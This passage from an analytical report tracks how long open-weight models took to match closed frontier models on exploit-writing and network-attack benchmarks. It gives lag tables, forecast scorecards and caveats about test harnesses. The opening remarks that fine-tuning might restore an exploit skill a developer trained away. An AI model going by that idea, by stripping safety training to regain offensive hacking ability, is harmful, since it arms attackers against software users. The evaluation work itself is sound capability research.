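The curbs may have had more effect on exploit-writing. If someone runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and it scores zero, they won't know whether the model never had the skill or Moonshot trained it away. If Moonshot trained it away, fine-tuning might restore the skill.

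### How long it took

There are three reasonable dates for the first full exploit on ExploitBench by an open-weight model:

- 31 July, the date of the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version that Kang and colleagues later used to exploit two bugs. Nobody showed this until the autumn, and it took up to 2,000 turns.
- About 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which the Japanese institute later showed could exploit seven bugs within 300 turns.
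- 30 October, when the Japanese institute published that count. CAISI's average was high enough that it had probably seen full exploits in September.

The table shows the number of days to each of these from three possible starting points. The mid-February date is Cloutier and colleagues' estimate of when Anthropic finished training Mythos.

| Start of the count | Earliest capable weights, 31 July | GLM-5.3's weights, 28 August | Published count, 30 October | Match with 18 exploits |
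|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finishes training, mid-February | 166 | 194 | 257 | over 290 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | 115 | 143 | 206 | over 240 |
| Anthropic opens Fable 5 to the public, 9 June | 52 | 80 | 143 | over 175 |

The lag to first success ranges from under two months to more than eight. For a defender, the best figure is 115 days from the announcement, plus the few weeks that Anthropic's partners had the model before then. But a defender who followed only the published counts of full exploits on ExploitBench would have seen only zeros for open-weight models in August, and might have thought there was more time. The warning that month was the average score Z.ai itself reported for GLM-5.3, which was more than twice its predecessor's. GLM-5.3's weights were available three months before its count of full exploits was published.

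The last column has no end date yet. If Anthropic's judgement that GLM-5.3 is similar to Mythos Preview counts as a match, the lag to matching was also 143 days. By the stricter standard of 18 exploits, the lag was already over eight months in December and still growing. Adding six months to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement would have given a forecast of 7 October, which fell after the first exploit but before the eighteenth.

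The two dates are also further apart than in the illustrative forecast, which assumed that the first success would take three-quarters as long as the match. Even counting from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the actual ratio is already below 60%, and it falls every day that no model reaches 18.

Open-weight models caught up sooner on long attacks. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, came out on 4 November, 148 days after Mythos 5 was released. AISI concludes that the gap of 4 to 7 months "has broadly held". In July it had refused to assume that open-weight models would reproduce the spring's larger jumps on the same schedule, but on its simulated networks they more or less did.

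### How the forecasts did

Stamos's six-month forecast was good if he meant that open-weight models would catch up with the closed models of April. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83.1%, and its weights were available almost six weeks before the six months ended. Axios reports that it also beat Fable 5 on that test. However, CyberGym covers only known bugs, and Irregular's findings about memorised code are another reason for caution. If Stamos meant the closed models of October, he was wrong, because Barry estimated in October that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking ability.

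His prediction about ransomware is harder to score. The Firefox result suggests that a criminal with some skill and a thousand dollars could turn a fix into an exploit, but tests of models can't show whether ransomware groups are doing so.

Cheng and colleagues probably forecast too late a date for open-weight models to catch up. Anthropic itself said in September that models like Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3's weights came out 98 days after the forecast was made and 86 days before the forecast window opened. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights missed the window by 18 days. The forecast could still come true on its strictest reading, which requires an open-weight model to equal Mythos Preview's count of full exploits.

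Lambert's range of 6 to 18 months starts from when the closed lab has the ability. Counting from mid-February, GLM-5.3 took a little over six months, at the bottom of that range. Fortune reported a prediction in April that China would build its own version in five or six months and that an open-source one would follow within a year or two. If GLM-5.3 counts, China built its version about a month or two earlier than predicted. The open release beat the prediction by much more, because Z.ai published the model only two weeks after announcing it. The forecaster seems to have expected a long delay between building such a model and releasing it.

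When these forecasts were wrong, the predicted wait was usually too long. The two-case forecast would have looked better, since it gave a 38% chance of a first success by 28 August and a 19% chance of a match. But it deserves no credit for this because it was reconstructed after the results were known.

### One case, and an unusually good one for the open models

A program can grade every attempt at an exploit, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the figures of 115 or 143 days to other kinds of work, such as laboratory work. Lee and Brumley also published their test environments in May, three months before GLM-5.3, so open-weight developers had time to practise on similar tasks.

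The dates also depend on a handful of decisions by a few companies. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, the published count of full exploits by open-weight models on ExploitBench might have stayed at zero until Kang and colleagues modified the harness. Moonshot had a much larger model in July, but it scored zero. With so few developers, one company's choice of training tasks can move the date of the first success by months.

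Using the spring 2026 zero scores on exploit tasks as a test also introduces selection bias. They make a good test because they ended within the year, while a zero that lasts three years attracts less attention. This selection favours short waits, as averaging only completed lags does, so one fast case is weak evidence of how long a typical zero lasts.

### Zeros that lasted

GLM-5.2 still had no full exploits after the Japanese institute fixed three settings in its harness. The new settings multiplied GLM-5.3's average by nearly 14 but raised GLM-5.2's by only a fifth. Some zeros are mainly caused by the test, but those three settings apparently weren't the main cause of this one. A better harness might still get an exploit out of GLM-5.2, as happened with DeepSeek.

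Kimi K3's July score of zero on full exploits also still stands, and the model still has no verified solutions on Irregular's FrontierCyber set. These results are weaker evidence, because outsiders have had the weights since the summer and may not have tried very hard or may not have published what they found.

The clearest zero at the end of the year comes from Zero Energy, the third of AISI's new networks. Unlike the other two, it has no route deliberately built in for the attacker, and a security review had found no known way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed all 12 attempts, though each model's true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

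In spring the leading closed model could write exploits that the open-weight models couldn't, and the same gap now appears on Zero Energy. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed. Mythos 5's failure shows that at least one leading closed model lacked the skill in June, so open-weight developers haven't had long to reproduce it. AISI expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.
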